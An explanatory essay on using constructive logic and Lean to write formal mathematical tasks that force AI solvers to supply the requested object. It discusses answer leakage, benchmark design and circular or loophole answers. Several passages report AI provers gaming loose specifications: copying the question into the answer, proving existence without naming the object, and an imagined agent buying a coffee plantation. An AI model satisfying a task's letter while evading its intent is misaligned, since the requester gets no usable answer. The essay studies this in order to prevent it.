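# Literal satisfaction and usable answers: using constructive logic to specify tasks for AI systems

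## How a true statement can fail to be an answer

In constructive logic, a proof that something exists must supply the thing itself. This logic arose from an early twentieth-century dispute over the foundations of mathematics, and computer scientists later adopted it because its proofs can run as programs. It can also help people who write formal tasks for AI systems. The person who sets such a task, called the requester, writes it as a formal statement, called the specification. The solver, which may be an AI system or a person, submits something that satisfies the specification. The requester can check every line of the submission, find no mistake, and still not have what they wanted.

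*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986) gives an example in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes. The first person looks, sees none, and asks where it is. The other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) quotes the exchange to argue that nobody can list in advance everything a request takes for granted, a difficulty that grows as AI agents act on requests without checking back. Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, a discussion of how language works in ordinary life, says that it depends whether the "yes" was true, and that this is the wrong question anyway.

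### Two candidates and no answer

Mathematics has a stricter example, where loose wording isn't to blame. The claim is that there are irrational numbers a and b (numbers that are not ratios of whole numbers) such that a^b is rational. To prove it, we usually start with √2, which is irrational, and ask whether √2^√2 is rational.

Suppose √2^√2 is rational. Then a = b = √2 will do. Suppose instead that it is irrational. Then take a = √2^√2 and b = √2, and the exponents multiply:

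(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 · √2) = (√2)² = 2.

One of the two suppositions must hold, so the claim is true. But a requester who wanted one pair of numbers has two candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* points out that choosing between them requires knowing whether √2^√2 is rational, and the argument doesn't settle that.

√2^√2 is in fact irrational by the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, as Melikhov (2015) notes in *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic*. The theorem covers every power a^b in which a and b are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, a is neither 0 nor 1, and b is irrational. Such a power is never a root of a polynomial of that kind, so it is never rational. The pair from the second supposition is therefore the right one, but finding this out takes a much deeper theorem.

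There is an easier way to get a pair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, the power to which one must raise 2 to get 9. Since √2 is 2^(1/2),

√2^(log₂ 9) = (2^(log₂ 9))^(1/2) = 9^(1/2) = 3.

It remains to show that log₂ 9 and √2 are irrational. If log₂ 9 were p/q, with p and q positive whole numbers, then 2^p would equal 9^q, which is impossible because 2^p is even and 9^q is odd. If √2 were p/q in lowest terms, then p² would equal 2q², so p would be even. But then q would also be even, and the fraction would not be in lowest terms.

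In logic, the property that the requested object must have is called the condition, written P(x), and an object that has it is called a witness. Here the witness is the pair (√2, log₂ 9). A constructive proof lets us compute a witness for every existence claim it makes. A classical proof may also use excluded middle and the axiom of choice, so it does not always yield a witness.

Both irrationality arguments above are proofs by contradiction, which constructive logic allows for negative statements because it takes "not p" to mean that assuming p leads to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the belief that it forbids such proofs as a common misunderstanding. Constructive logic does not allow an argument that assumes there is no x with some property, reaches a contradiction, and concludes that there is one. Such an argument shows only that the absence of x is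 contradictory, and it may give no hint of how to find x. In 1890, David Hilbert proved that certain algebraic systems have finite sets of generators without exhibiting any, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that his colleague Paul Gordan called the result theology. Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's, later wrote that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

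### Formulas as tasks

The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer wanted to rid mathematics of such proofs, and in 1930 his student Arend Heyting published formal rules for intuitionistic logic, the logic that would remain without them. Two years later the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed reading the formulas of this logic as tasks to carry out, whereas Brouwer and Heyting read them as statements held to a stricter standard of truth. Kolmogorov said his reading required no new philosophy, only the ordinary practice of solving problems, such as constructing a figure with ruler and compass.

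Rodin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Calculus of Problems and Its Legacy*, reproduces two of Kolmogorov's examples. One task is to find four whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, such that x^n + y^n = z^n. The other is to prove that Fermat's Last Theorem, which denies that there are any such positive numbers, is false. Anyone who had the four numbers could refute the theorem at once. But someone might have refuted it by deriving a contradiction, and still have had no numbers to show. As statements, "there are four such numbers" and "the theorem is false" are equivalent. As tasks they differ, and the difference is the four numbers. (Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, so nobody will now complete either task.)

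The account that came out of this work goes by the name of the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov interpretation. It explains a compound task through its parts. Melikhov (2025), in *A joint logic of problems and propositions*, states the clauses in Kolmogorov's language:

- A solution of "A and B" is a solution of A together with a solution of B.
- A solution of "A or B" is an explicit choice of A or of B, with a solution of the chosen task.
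- A solution of "if A then B" is a general method that turns any solution of A into a solution of B.
- A solution of "for all x, A(x)" is a general method that solves A(x) for each x.
- A solution of "there is an x such that A(x)" is a solution of A(x) for some explicitly chosen x.

"Not A" is short for "if A then absurdity", where absurdity is a task that has no solutions. The clauses for "or" and "there is" differ most from classical logic. In classical logic, "A or B" means that A and B cannot both be false, and "there is an x that meets a condition" means that the condition cannot fail for every x.

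Combining the clauses turns "For every whole number n there is a prime greater than n" into a request for a method that takes n and returns a prime, together with a proof that the prime is greater than n. Euclid's argument gives such a method. It multiplies the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and returns the result's smallest factor greater than 1. That factor is prime, and it exceeds n because dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1.

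Kolmogorov required a "general method" to be a finite sequence of steps that one knows before anybody chooses the value of x. This requirement matters because, as Anne Troelstra and Dirk van Dalen observed in their textbook on constructivism, the clauses alone do not rule out classical logic. If "method" could mean any function in the sense of set theory, "A or not A" would always have a solution. If A has a solution, that solution will serve. If A has none, the empty function solves "not A", because it must turn every solution of A into a solution of absurdity, and there are none to turn. Either way a solution exists, but nobody knows which one it is, so "A or not A" counts as solved without anyone having a usable answer.

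A second puzzle shows what else a solution must contain. Take the task of proving, for all positive whole numbers x, y, z and every n greater than 2, that x^n + y^n is not z^n. For any particular four numbers a computer can multiply out and compare. That looks like a general method, and by the "for all" clause it would seem to make Fermat's Last Theorem trivial. The logician Georg Kreisel's answer was that a solution must include a proof that it is a solution. Multiplying out is easy; the hard part is to prove that the comparison comes out the right way every time. Melikhov finds the same demand in Proclus's ancient commentary on Euclid and calls it the Proclus–Kreisel principle. By this standard, a solver who hands over a program without any argument that it works has done part of the task. (The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf keeps the construction and its verification apart in his type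 theory, and asks for the verification at a later stage.)

Kolmogorov wrote in a 1985 commentary that he had hoped for a single logic that would deal with both statements and tasks, and Melikhov has since built one. It has an operator that turns a task into the statement that the task has a solution, and another that turns a statement into the task of proving it. In this logic, a solution of a task yields a proof that the task has a solution, but such a proof does not in general yield a solution. The proof about √2^√2 shows how this happens. It completes the task "prove that the first pair works or the second pair works" but makes no progress on the task "prove that the first pair works, or prove that the second pair works", although the two differ only in where "prove" appears.

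### Excluded middle, decidability and choice

Excluded middle is the law that for every statement P, either P or not P holds. The irrational-power proof used it once, on the statement that √2^√2 is rational. When the law is read as a task, the task is to find one method that takes any problem and either solves it or derives a contradiction from assuming it has a solution. Kolmogorov, quoted by Rodin, remarked that a reader who does not think himself omniscient will probably find that he has not solved this problem.

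Unlike Brouwer, Kolmogorov kept the law of excluded middle for statements. The continuum hypothesis shows why one might want to distinguish statements from tasks. It states that every infinite set of real numbers has the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. The statement "the hypothesis is true or it is false" follows in one line from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, by excluded middle. But Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC cannot disprove the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it. Melikhov points out that the task "prove it or disprove it from ZFC" therefore has no solution, even though the corresponding either-or statement is a theorem.

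Kolmogorov's separation also has a practical use. A requester can insist on an explicit object, such as the actual numbers, and still accept a classical proof that it meets the condition, including one that uses excluded middle.

The difficulty does not arise for decidable properties, those for which some procedure always ends with the correct yes or no. Being prime is decidable, since one can try every smaller divisor. For a decidable property, "P or not P" is constructively sound because running the procedure shows which of the two holds. Being equal to zero is not decidable for real numbers in general, because a computer handles a real number only through finite approximations. Even if the first million digits after the decimal point are zeros, the next could be a 1.

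The axiom of choice states that if every x in a set A is related in a given way to some y in a set B, then there is a function that picks such a y for each x. On the constructive reading, this seems almost too obvious to need an axiom, because anyone who has solved the "if" part already has a method that returns a y. We may lack such a method when we know only that the candidates cannot all be missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that works for any statement P. Let S be the set that contains 0 if P is true and 1 if P is false. S cannot be empty, because P would then be neither true nor false, which is a contradiction. But a procedure that returned a member of S would let us determine whether P is true, and a procedure that did so for every set of this form would settle every question in mathematics. The classical axiom states that the choosing function exists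 but gives no rule for computing it.

### Statements and data in Lean

Martin-Löf noticed that Kolmogorov's tasks are close to programming. In a passage that Melikhov quotes, he rereads "a is a method of solving the problem A" as "a is a program that meets the specification A". Lean, a programming language and proof checker, works on this principle. Every expression in Lean has a type, as the number 3 has the type of natural numbers. A mathematical statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs, so proving a statement means writing a program of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the types fit. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean does, however, distinguish propositions from data types. It treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal and drops them when it compiles a program, so a proof of a proposition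 carries no usable content. A program can store and print a member of a data type, such as a number or a list, and compare it with others. Lean's ordinary "there is" forms a proposition, so a program cannot in general extract x from a proof of "there is an x such that P(x)", even if the person who wrote the proof supplied a particular number. To get the number into a program, the requester has to ask for a data type, for instance the type of numbers x paired with a proof of P(x). Even then the result may not run, because Lean also has an axiom of choice, from which excluded middle follows, and a solver can use it to define a member of a data type that no computer can evaluate. The requester therefore also has to ask for a computable definition, one that Lean can compile into a program that runs.

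### Withheld objects and unwanted ones

The first reply, "yes", affirmed that there was water in the refrigerator but gave no object, because it left out where the water was. The second reply gave an object, the water in the cells of an eggplant. That water meets the condition "water in the refrigerator", but it isn't what anyone who wants a drink means.

These failures need different remedies. A solver withholds the object when it only proves classically that one exists. It also withholds the object, less openly, when it gives a circular answer that restates the question, such as "the least number with property P". Constructive logic addresses withholding directly because it changes what counts as a solution. Under its clause for "there is", a bare "yes" does not complete the task, so the first reply would have had to mention the eggplant.

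Constructive logic does not rule out an unwanted object that meets the stated condition. Suppose a requester hopes to factor a large number N and asks for a whole number greater than 1 that divides it. N itself is a correct, explicit answer with a one-line proof. Schneier and Raghavan imagine an AI agent that is sent for coffee and buys a coffee plantation. No rule of proof would have prevented the purchase, because the condition allows more than the requester had in mind.

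Researchers disagree about how far a better condition can repair this. Winograd (1987) held that words have no definition apart from the conversations in which people use them. In his hospital example, whether a generic drug satisfies a request for the brand-name one depends on standard practice and local regulations. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was more hopeful about formal methods. He liked the refrigerator question in Winograd and Flores's book and conceded that some of the book's examples were difficult for the formalisms AI had used until then (McCarthy, 1986). He thought that handling them would require extending non-monotonic reasoning considerably, so that new facts can invalidate earlier conclusions, and perhaps developing a formal theory of contexts.

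The prospects are better for mathematical tasks than for errands, since the requester can at least write the condition down exactly. An explicit object, even a useless one, also gives the requester something to inspect, whereas the person at the refrigerator found out about the misunderstanding only by asking where.

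## Deciding what kind of thing is being requested

The question at the refrigerator had a yes-or-no form, but the person who asked it wanted to find some water. Anyone who writes a formal task has to decide first what kind of thing to request, because a correct solution to one kind of request can be useless as a solution to another. Most requests are one of six kinds. The table lists the logical form of each, what the solver must hand over, and the easiest way to satisfy a careless version. In the row for rules, R(x, y) means that y is a good output for the input x.

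| Request | Logical form | What the solver hands over | Careless version and its cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | P, or not P | A choice of one side, with a proof of it | "P or not P" as one classical statement: cite excluded middle |
| Find one | An x such that P(x) | x, with a proof of P(x) | "There is such an x": prove that there cannot fail to be one |
| Find all | A set S such that, for every x, x is in S exactly when P(x) | S, with a proof in each direction | "Everything in S has the property": offer the empty set |
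| Find the best | An x such that P(x), and no better y has P(y) | x, with a proof of each part | "An x such that P(x)": offer any x that qualifies |
| Give a rule | An f such that, for every x, R(x, f(x)) | f, with a proof that it works for every x | "Every x has a good y": prove it without giving a rule |
| Prove a claim | Q | A proof of Q | A weaker claim than the requester meant: prove that |

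*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes a "find the best" problem from a US school contest. Triangle ABC has AB = BC, and I is the centre of its inscribed circle. The perimeters of ABC and AIC are in the ratio 125 to 6, and all sides of both triangles are whole numbers. The task is to find the smallest possible AB, which is 245. With AC = 10 and AI = CI = 7, the perimeters are 500 and 24, which are in the required ratio. Doubling every length also meets the conditions, so a specification without the word "smallest" would accept 490. A specification that asked only for a number that AB never falls below would accept 1. Experts make this second mistake too. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, found 16 statements in two standard collections of formal problems that did not require anything to reach the claimed maximum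 or minimum.

They also found that the Lean version of a "find all" problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad required a proof that every solution lies in certain ranges, but left out the converse, that every number in those ranges is a solution. If the solver had been free to choose the ranges, the whole number line would have been accepted. Requiring both proofs rules out the number line and the empty set, but still allows the circular answer "the set of all x with the property" unless the requester also restricts the form of the answer.

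When the requester supplies the whole claim, the solver supplies only a proof, so the usefulness of the answer depends on the claim. A 1972 Olympiad problem asks for a proof that any ten different two-digit numbers contain two disjoint groups with the same sum. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that a human-written Lean version omits the requirement that the groups be non-empty. Two empty groups both have the sum 0, so the Lean statement is true whatever the ten numbers are.

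"Prove this claim" is sometimes the right request even for an existence statement. If the requester only needs to know that the statement is true, for example to use it as a step in a longer argument, a classical proof is enough.

### Yes-or-no questions

Suppose the question is whether there is an integer n such that n² + 1 = 0. A requester who doesn't know the answer cannot simply ask for a proof that there is one, because if there isn't, the solver can never finish. The seemingly neutral wording, "there is such an integer, or there is not", has the form "P or not P", which is true in classical logic by excluded middle. Lean can prove it in a single line that works for every yes-or-no question, and the proof doesn't show which answer is correct. Hirtz and colleagues call this the "Polarity Cheat".

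On the constructive reading, the solver must choose a side and then prove it. Here the choice is "no", because the square of an integer is never negative, so n² + 1 is at least 1. This is a real task for any particular P. Its difficulty depends on P, and it is impossible for the continuum hypothesis in ZFC.

The wording of a request matters even in constructive logic. The statement "it is impossible that neither P nor not P holds" sounds like excluded middle, but it has a constructive proof for every P. Suppose "P or not P" led to a contradiction. Then P would lead to one too, since P implies "P or not P". This is what "not P" means, so "not P" holds. But "not P" also implies "P or not P", which contradicts the supposition. Because the proof doesn't depend on what P is, a requester who puts the question in this doubly negative form learns nothing about P from a proof in either classical or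 constructive logic.

When the task is to decide whether P is true, the answer must be an explicit "yes" or "no", but the proof of that answer can be classical. If P is a claim that some object exists, the requester should also decide whether a "yes" must come with the object, which would make the task partly a "find one".

### A good output for every input, or one rule for all

"For every whole number there is a larger one" is true, and "there is one whole number larger than all the others" is false. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Requests for a rule involve a similar but less obvious difference:

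- Every input has a good output: for every x there is a y such that R(x, y).
- One rule gives a good output for every input: there is an f such that, for every x, R(x, f(x)).

If the inputs are whole numbers and a good output is any larger number, the rule n + 1 makes both statements true. In a second case, the inputs are computer programs and the good output is the correct label, "stops" or "runs forever". In classical logic, every program has a correct label, because it either stops or it doesn't. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can give the correct label for every program. A solver can therefore prove the first statement in one line, but a requester who wanted a rule that a computer can follow has asked for something impossible.

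A constructive proof that every x has a y cannot be separated from a rule for finding y, because the proof's method for getting y from x is that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* quotes the constructive mathematician Errett Bishop: "a choice is implied by the very meaning of existence". So there is no constructive proof that every program has a correct label, or at least none from which we could compute the labels.

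In classical mathematics, the step from the first statement to the second is in general the axiom of choice. We need the axiom only when nothing singles out one output. Each program has exactly one correct label, so "the function that gives each program its correct label" defines a function without the axiom, although nobody can compute it. Similarly, we can take the smaller number from any pair of real numbers, but there is no obvious way to take one member from each pair of sets of real numbers. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that the other standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that a choosing function exists for every countable collection of such pairs. With the axiom, the function exists, but we still don't know what it chooses. Baire, Borel and Lebesgue objected to this soon after Ernst Zermelo introduced the axiom in 1904.

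The axiom of choice implies excluded middle, even though choice is harmless on the constructive reading. For any statement A, define two subsets of {0, 1}. U contains x if A is true or x = 0, and V contains x if A is true or x = 1. So U always contains 0, and V always contains 1. Suppose a function K picks a member from each set. If K picks 1 from U or 0 from V, then A must be true, because those numbers are in those sets only if A is true. Otherwise K picks 0 from U and 1 from V. If A were true, U and V would be the same set and K would have picked the same number from both, so A is false. In every case we learn whether A is true.

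The argument assumes that K depends only on a set's members. A constructive procedure, however, works from a description of its input, and U and V have different descriptions even when they have the same members. The procedure can therefore take 0 from one and 1 from the other without implying anything about A. The encyclopedia's example is the rule "count the words in the description", which gives 3 for "rational featherless biped" and 2 for "human being", though both describe the same creatures.

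Suppose a requester asks for a rule that takes a real number and returns a larger whole number. A program that reads an approximation and rounds up generously satisfies the request, but it may return 3 for one series of approximations to the number 2 and 4 for another. If the requester needs the same output for the same number, however it is approximated, the specification has to include that requirement, which may make an easy task impossible.

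### Three ways to write a question

Hirtz and colleagues built Sage, a system that translates mathematical problems from English into Lean for other systems to prove. They distinguish assertions, which already contain the claim to prove, from questions, which ask for an unknown value or object. An assertion can become a Lean theorem with little change, but a question can't, because a theorem has to state a claim. One of their test problems gives the equation 4^n = 64² and asks for n. This question can be turned into a formal target in three ways.

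The translator can insert the answer and write "if 4^n = 64², then n = 6". This gives an ordinary theorem that existing provers can work on. But somebody has to know the answer beforehand, and the solver no longer has to find it. If the translator mistakenly writes 5, Lean still accepts the statement, since at this stage it checks only that the statement is well-formed. The mistake shows up only when provers fail, and a failed search looks much the same whether the statement is false or just hard to prove.

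The second way is to leave a placeholder. The translator defines "answer" as a number to be filled in later and states that 4^answer = 64². Lean marks such gaps with the keyword "sorry". This leaves the question open, and nobody needs to know the answer in advance. However, the solver must edit a definition as well as write a proof, and the usual test programs let a prover fill in only the proof.

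The translator can instead assert that an answer exists, as in "there is exactly one n such that 4^n = 64²". The translator then doesn't need to know the answer or edit the question. But the target is a proposition, so Lean will accept a proof from which no program can extract n. In this form, a yes-or-no question can be proved by excluded middle without determining which answer is correct, and a "find all" question can be answered circularly by restating its condition.

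Hirtz and colleagues conclude that a translator without the answer cannot turn an open question into a single proposition without accepting one of these drawbacks. This conclusion depends largely on the restriction to a single proposition, since a requester can avoid the dilemma by asking for a member of a data type instead. Hirtz and colleagues supply templates for such requests, but in their main experiment Sage wrote existence statements.

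### Answers that leak into the question

That experiment measured how often a translator inserts an answer into a question it is translating, which Hirtz and colleagues call answer leakage. They gave the translator 300 competition problems, nearly all of them questions, without solutions or proofs. For each translation that Lean accepted, a language model then decided whether the original was an assertion or a question and, if it was a question, whether the Lean version contained a specific answer. Even a correct answer counted as a leak, because it changes the task from finding an answer to checking one.

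The comparison used two systems built on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. One translated each problem in a single prompt. Sage divided the work into four stages. The first restates the question as a claim without solving it, the second separates definitions and assumptions from the goal, the third writes the Lean code, and the fourth tidies the file. Both systems then had up to five rounds of correction, using Lean's error messages and a critique of the meaning. The single prompt leaked the answer in 202 translations (70.9%), and Sage in 8 (2.7%). The percentages seem to have slightly different denominators, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. Of the 202 leaked answers, 98 were false, so in those cases the next system would have received a statement it could not prove.

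The division into stages explains the drop better than the corrections do. Without any correction rounds, the leak rate was 1.0% with the four stages and 72.6% with the single prompt. When the single prompt also told the model not to solve the problem, the leak rate was still 63.0%, and fewer of the translations were acceptable overall. Presumably a model that sees a contest problem and has to produce a finished theorem will work out the answer along the way, whatever its instructions.

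Leakage can also make a translator look better than it is. The usual measure counts a translation as successful if it compiles and a second model approves it four times out of four. On that measure, the single prompt with corrections beat Sage by 55.3% to 50.3%. The second model's instructions include examples that favour inserted answers. When Hirtz and colleagues excluded translations with leaks, the single prompt with corrections scored 18.0% and Sage scored 48.7%.

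A low leakage rate shows that the question survived translation, but not that a solver will have to answer it.

### Making the solver find the answer too

Liu and colleagues look at the same problem from the solver's side. They use "Easy Mode" for tasks where the formal statement already contains the answer, as it does in most tests of AI provers. In "Hard Mode", the solver must fill two gaps in the statement, first the answer and then a proof that it is correct. The statement must not supply anything a human contestant would have to work out. Lean experts rewrote two well-known collections, miniF2F and FIMO, to this standard. Two others, PutnamBench and CombiBench, already supported it.

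Their own solver, Discover and Prove, uses one model to find the answer in ordinary language and check its own reasoning. The solver then writes the answer into the first gap and passes the resulting theorem to a separate prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, which gets 32 attempts. The table covers only the problems that require an answer.

| Collection | Correct answer found in words | Answer given and formally proved |
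|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (undergraduate contest) | 293 of 340 | 19 of 340 |
| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 32 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| miniF2F-Hard (mostly school contests) | 197 of 197 | 168 of 197 |
| FIMO-Hard (Olympiad shortlists) | 43 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

On PutnamBench the solver found 86% of the answers but proved fewer than 6%, so the hard part was the proving. Of the 36 problems Liu and colleagues report as solved, 17 were ordinary proof tasks with no answer to find. In Easy Mode, where the answers are supplied, the same prover solved 43 of the 660 problems, only seven more. Hiding the answer hurt much more when the prover had to find and prove the answer by itself. It then solved 57 of the 244 miniF2F problems, against 201 with the separate answer-finder. Some of its attempts also "succeeded" by copying the question into the answer, and Liu and colleagues had to remove these by hand.

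Discover and Prove also inserts a guessed answer into a theorem, which counted as leakage in Sage's experiment. But here the solver makes the guess, after the task has been specified. If the guess is wrong, the proof fails and the solver can try another. According to Sun and colleagues, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked this way, generating hundreds of candidate answers and trying to prove the theorem that each one produced. When the translator guesses, the guess becomes part of the specification, and the solver has no authority to change it.

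The low proving rates are already out of date. *LEAP* (2026) lists three systems that plan, test and repair their proofs over many steps, and each proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2, working alone, proved none of them in 128 attempts per problem. But most systems are still tested with the answers supplied. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues counted 33 entries on the PutnamBench leaderboard for Lean that had received the answers and 2 that had not. Their own system, one of those 2, solved 17 of 346 answer-finding problems under a rule that also excluded circular answers. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026) still describes a PutnamBench run in which the solver receives each theorem together with its answer. Anyone who uses a PutnamBench score to choose a solver for "find one" or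 "find all" tasks should check whether the solver was given the answers.

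## Writing the task so that a solution must contain the object

Suppose a requester wants a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91. The condition fits on one line of Lean, but the target can be written in at least three ways. Each `sorry` is a gap for the solver to fill.

```lean
def P (n : Nat) : Prop := 1 < n ∧ n < 91 ∧ n ∣ 91

-- Existence theorem
theorem exists_factor : ∃ n, P n := by sorry

-- Separate definition, followed by a theorem about it
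def factor : Nat := sorry
theorem factor_ok : P factor := by sorry

-- Paired target: a number together with a proof
def factorWithProof : {n : Nat // P n} := sorry
```

Here ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ∣ means "divides". The last line uses the data type {n : Nat // P n}, each member of which is a number n paired with a proof of P(n).

A solver who knows that 7 is a factor can complete any of these. In fact, the same text works for the existence theorem and for the paired target:

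```lean
⟨7, by unfold P; decide⟩
```

It gives the number 7 and then a proof, in which Lean replaces P with its definition and uses calculation to check the inequalities and the division. In the existence theorem, Lean drops the 7 along with the rest of the proof. A program can retrieve the 7 from the paired target by writing `factorWithProof.val`. The separate definition gives the number its own name, and the theorem only has to show that the number is correct.

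A solver can prove the existence theorem without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave remainder 1 on division by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime and must have a factor other than 1 and itself. This argument does not identify 7 or 13 as factors. For a number with several hundred digits, a computer can run the same test in moments even when nobody can find a factor.

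AI systems often give this kind of proof when the specification allows it. In *Construction-Verification*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the example of finding the point of a solid ball nearest to its centre. The answer is the centre, and a proof of the existence theorem could name it. But they report that language models tend to argue that the ball is closed and bounded, that distance is continuous, and that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum somewhere. Lean accepts this proof even though it never mentions the centre.

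### Why a program cannot read the number out of a proof

Lean normally doesn't allow a program to recover the number from a proof of an existence theorem, even if the proof names one, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Suppose one proof that 91 has a factor uses 7 and another uses 13. A program that could read the number out of a proof would return 7 for the first and 13 for the second. But because the two proofs count as equal, the outputs would have to be equal too. Then 7 would equal 13, and a solver could prove anything from that contradiction.

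Lean therefore reports an error whenever a definition takes a proof apart to produce data. According to the Lean reference manual, this happens even if the data is only an intermediate step inside another proof. A proof may still take apart another proof to establish a proposition. Mathematicians do this when they write "let n be such a number" and then use n to prove something.

Some propositions are exempt from this restriction. Cheval (2021) asked on the Lean forum why a program may return the number 0 after taking apart a proof of "a = b" or "p and q", but not after taking apart a proof of "p or q". Joachim Breitner gave the rule when answering a similar question from Cheung (2024). A proposition is exempt if there is at most one way to build a proof of it, and if everything that goes into the proof is either another proof or already visible in the statement. "p or q" isn't exempt because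 its proof can take two forms. "There is an n such that P(n)" isn't exempt either, because although its proof has only one form, the proof contains n, which the statement doesn't reveal.

### Defining the object before proving anything about it

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, AMBER, around the separate definition. It has 200 problems in optimisation, convex analysis, numerical algebra and probability. Half are ordinary course exercises and half are at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. In 118 of them the solver only has to prove a given statement. In the other 82 it has to construct something and then verify it:

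- In 42 problems the solver writes an expression for the answer. For example, if A is a symmetric positive-definite matrix and b a vector, the minimum of ½xᵀAx − bᵀx is at x = A⁻¹b. The solver has to define this x before proving that it is the minimum.
- In 21 problems the solver writes an algorithm. The template supplies the starting point, and the solver fills in the rule that leads from one step to the next. It then proves, for instance, that the steps converge.
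- In 19 problems the solver rewrites a problem in a standard form and proves the two versions equivalent. This means that every permitted solution of either version has a counterpart in the other with the same value.

The general template for rewriting a problem doesn't restrict the form of the new version, so a solver could hand back the original and prove it equivalent to itself. AMBER's more specific types can exclude some of these circular answers. Its type for linear programs, for instance, requires the solver to supply the vectors and matrices of coefficients that define a linear objective and linear constraints. A problem that minimises the largest absolute value in a matrix doesn't have that form, so the solver has to convert it.

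Given 16 attempts per problem, the models solved only 4 to 6% of the 200 problems and none of the 100 hard ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro each solved 12, GPT-5.1 solved 9, and two models trained specifically to write Lean proofs, Goedel Prover-32B and Kimina Prover-72B, solved 8 each. Yang and colleagues conclude that heavy training on proofs makes a model worse at following instructions to construct something first. The evidence is weak, since GPT-5.1 beat the specialised models by a single problem. The paper also breaks down its main results by field and difficulty but not by type of task, so they don't show whether constructing was harder for the models than proving.

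The low rates are also weak evidence about current solvers, because the models date from 2025 and wrote each attempt as a complete file in one go. Yang and colleagues sorted 3,189 error messages from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that nearly half came from theorems or definitions that do not exist in Lean's library. A solver that can run Lean discovers such mistakes immediately. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large collection of research problems in Lean, started by Google DeepMind. Of 100 non-open statements in the collection, GPT 5.6 Luna proved 26.5% in single attempts without tools and 62% with Lean tools.

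Yang and colleagues also compared three prompts on the 100 problems in optimisation and convex analysis. The model solved 8 when told to construct an object and then verify it, 6 when just given the file to complete, and 5 when asked only for a proof. These differences are too small to confirm their conclusion that explicit instructions are essential. Even in the case most favourable to that conclusion, where the 5 problems were all among the 8, the two prompts disagreed on only three problems. If the prompts were equally effective, all three would favour the same one by chance one time in four. Also, 54 of the 100 problems were plain proof tasks, with nothing to construct, and they give the number of problems as 20 in an appendix. More usefully, they observed that models asked only for a proof often fell back on Lean's choice axiom.

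Some of the same researchers later returned to fixed statements. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned textbook exercises in applied mathematics into 1,000 Lean theorems, using a procedure that allowed questions to be rewritten as statements to prove. This simplifies scoring, but if the exercise asked for an object, the theorem must either already contain that object or state only that it exists.

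The Formal Conjectures project, whose collection now has 7,559 statements, changed in the other direction. It used to mark a missing answer inside the theorem itself, with the expression `answer(sorry)`. It now gives the answer a definition of its own. A request for the smallest factor of 91 would have changed like this:

```lean
-- Before
theorem least_factor : IsLeast {n | P n} (answer(sorry)) := by sorry

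-- Now
def least_factor.answer : Nat := sorry

@[question value]
theorem least_factor : IsLeast {n | P n} least_factor.answer := by sorry
```

One reason for the change was that external checking tools can handle an ordinary definition more easily than a special marker. Another was that the marker made mistakes more likely in yes-or-no questions, which had the form "claim if and only if `answer(sorry)`". Erdős Problem 274 asks whether a group can be divided into two or more cosets (shifted copies of its subgroups) that all have different sizes. An early Lean version introduced the group before the "if and only if". With "true" in place of the marker, the statement meant that every group can be divided in this way, and with "false", that none can. If some groups can and others can't, neither version is provable. The corrected statement concerns whether any such group exists. For yes-or-no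 questions, the project now states the claim directly, and a solver who thinks the claim is false proves its negation.

A separate definition also fixes the type of the answer in advance, so the solver can't change the question by choosing a different type. Suppose the theorem is 1 / 2 * 2 = `sorry`, with no type given. If the solver fills the gap with a rational number, Lean treats the whole equation as one about rationals, and the answer is 1. If the solver fills it with a natural number, Lean rounds 1 / 2 down to 0, and the answer is 0. A separate definition also lets a requester who already knows the answer hide it from the solver without changing the theorem.

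Lean still cannot check whether an answer is informative, and an earlier guide to *Formal Conjectures* warned that circular answers would pass. The newer paper leaves that check to mathematicians, or to AI systems capable of it.

### Asking for an object and its proof together

Hirtz and colleagues call their templates "type-theoretic locks". Each puts everything into a single target in a data type, so the solver has only one gap to fill. Here is the one for finding all real numbers x such that x² − 4 = 0, slightly abbreviated:

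```lean
def roots : {L : List ℝ // L.Nodup ∧ ∀ x, x ∈ L ↔ x^2 - 4 = 0} := sorry
```

The solver must supply a list without repetitions that contains exactly the solutions, such as [2, −2]. The template uses a list because a set in Lean is just a property, so asking for a set would allow a circular answer. A list is either empty or an item followed by another list, so Lean rejects a bare property in its place. The template works only for problems with finitely many solutions. The solutions of the 1962 Olympiad problem fill a range of real numbers, so no list could contain them all.

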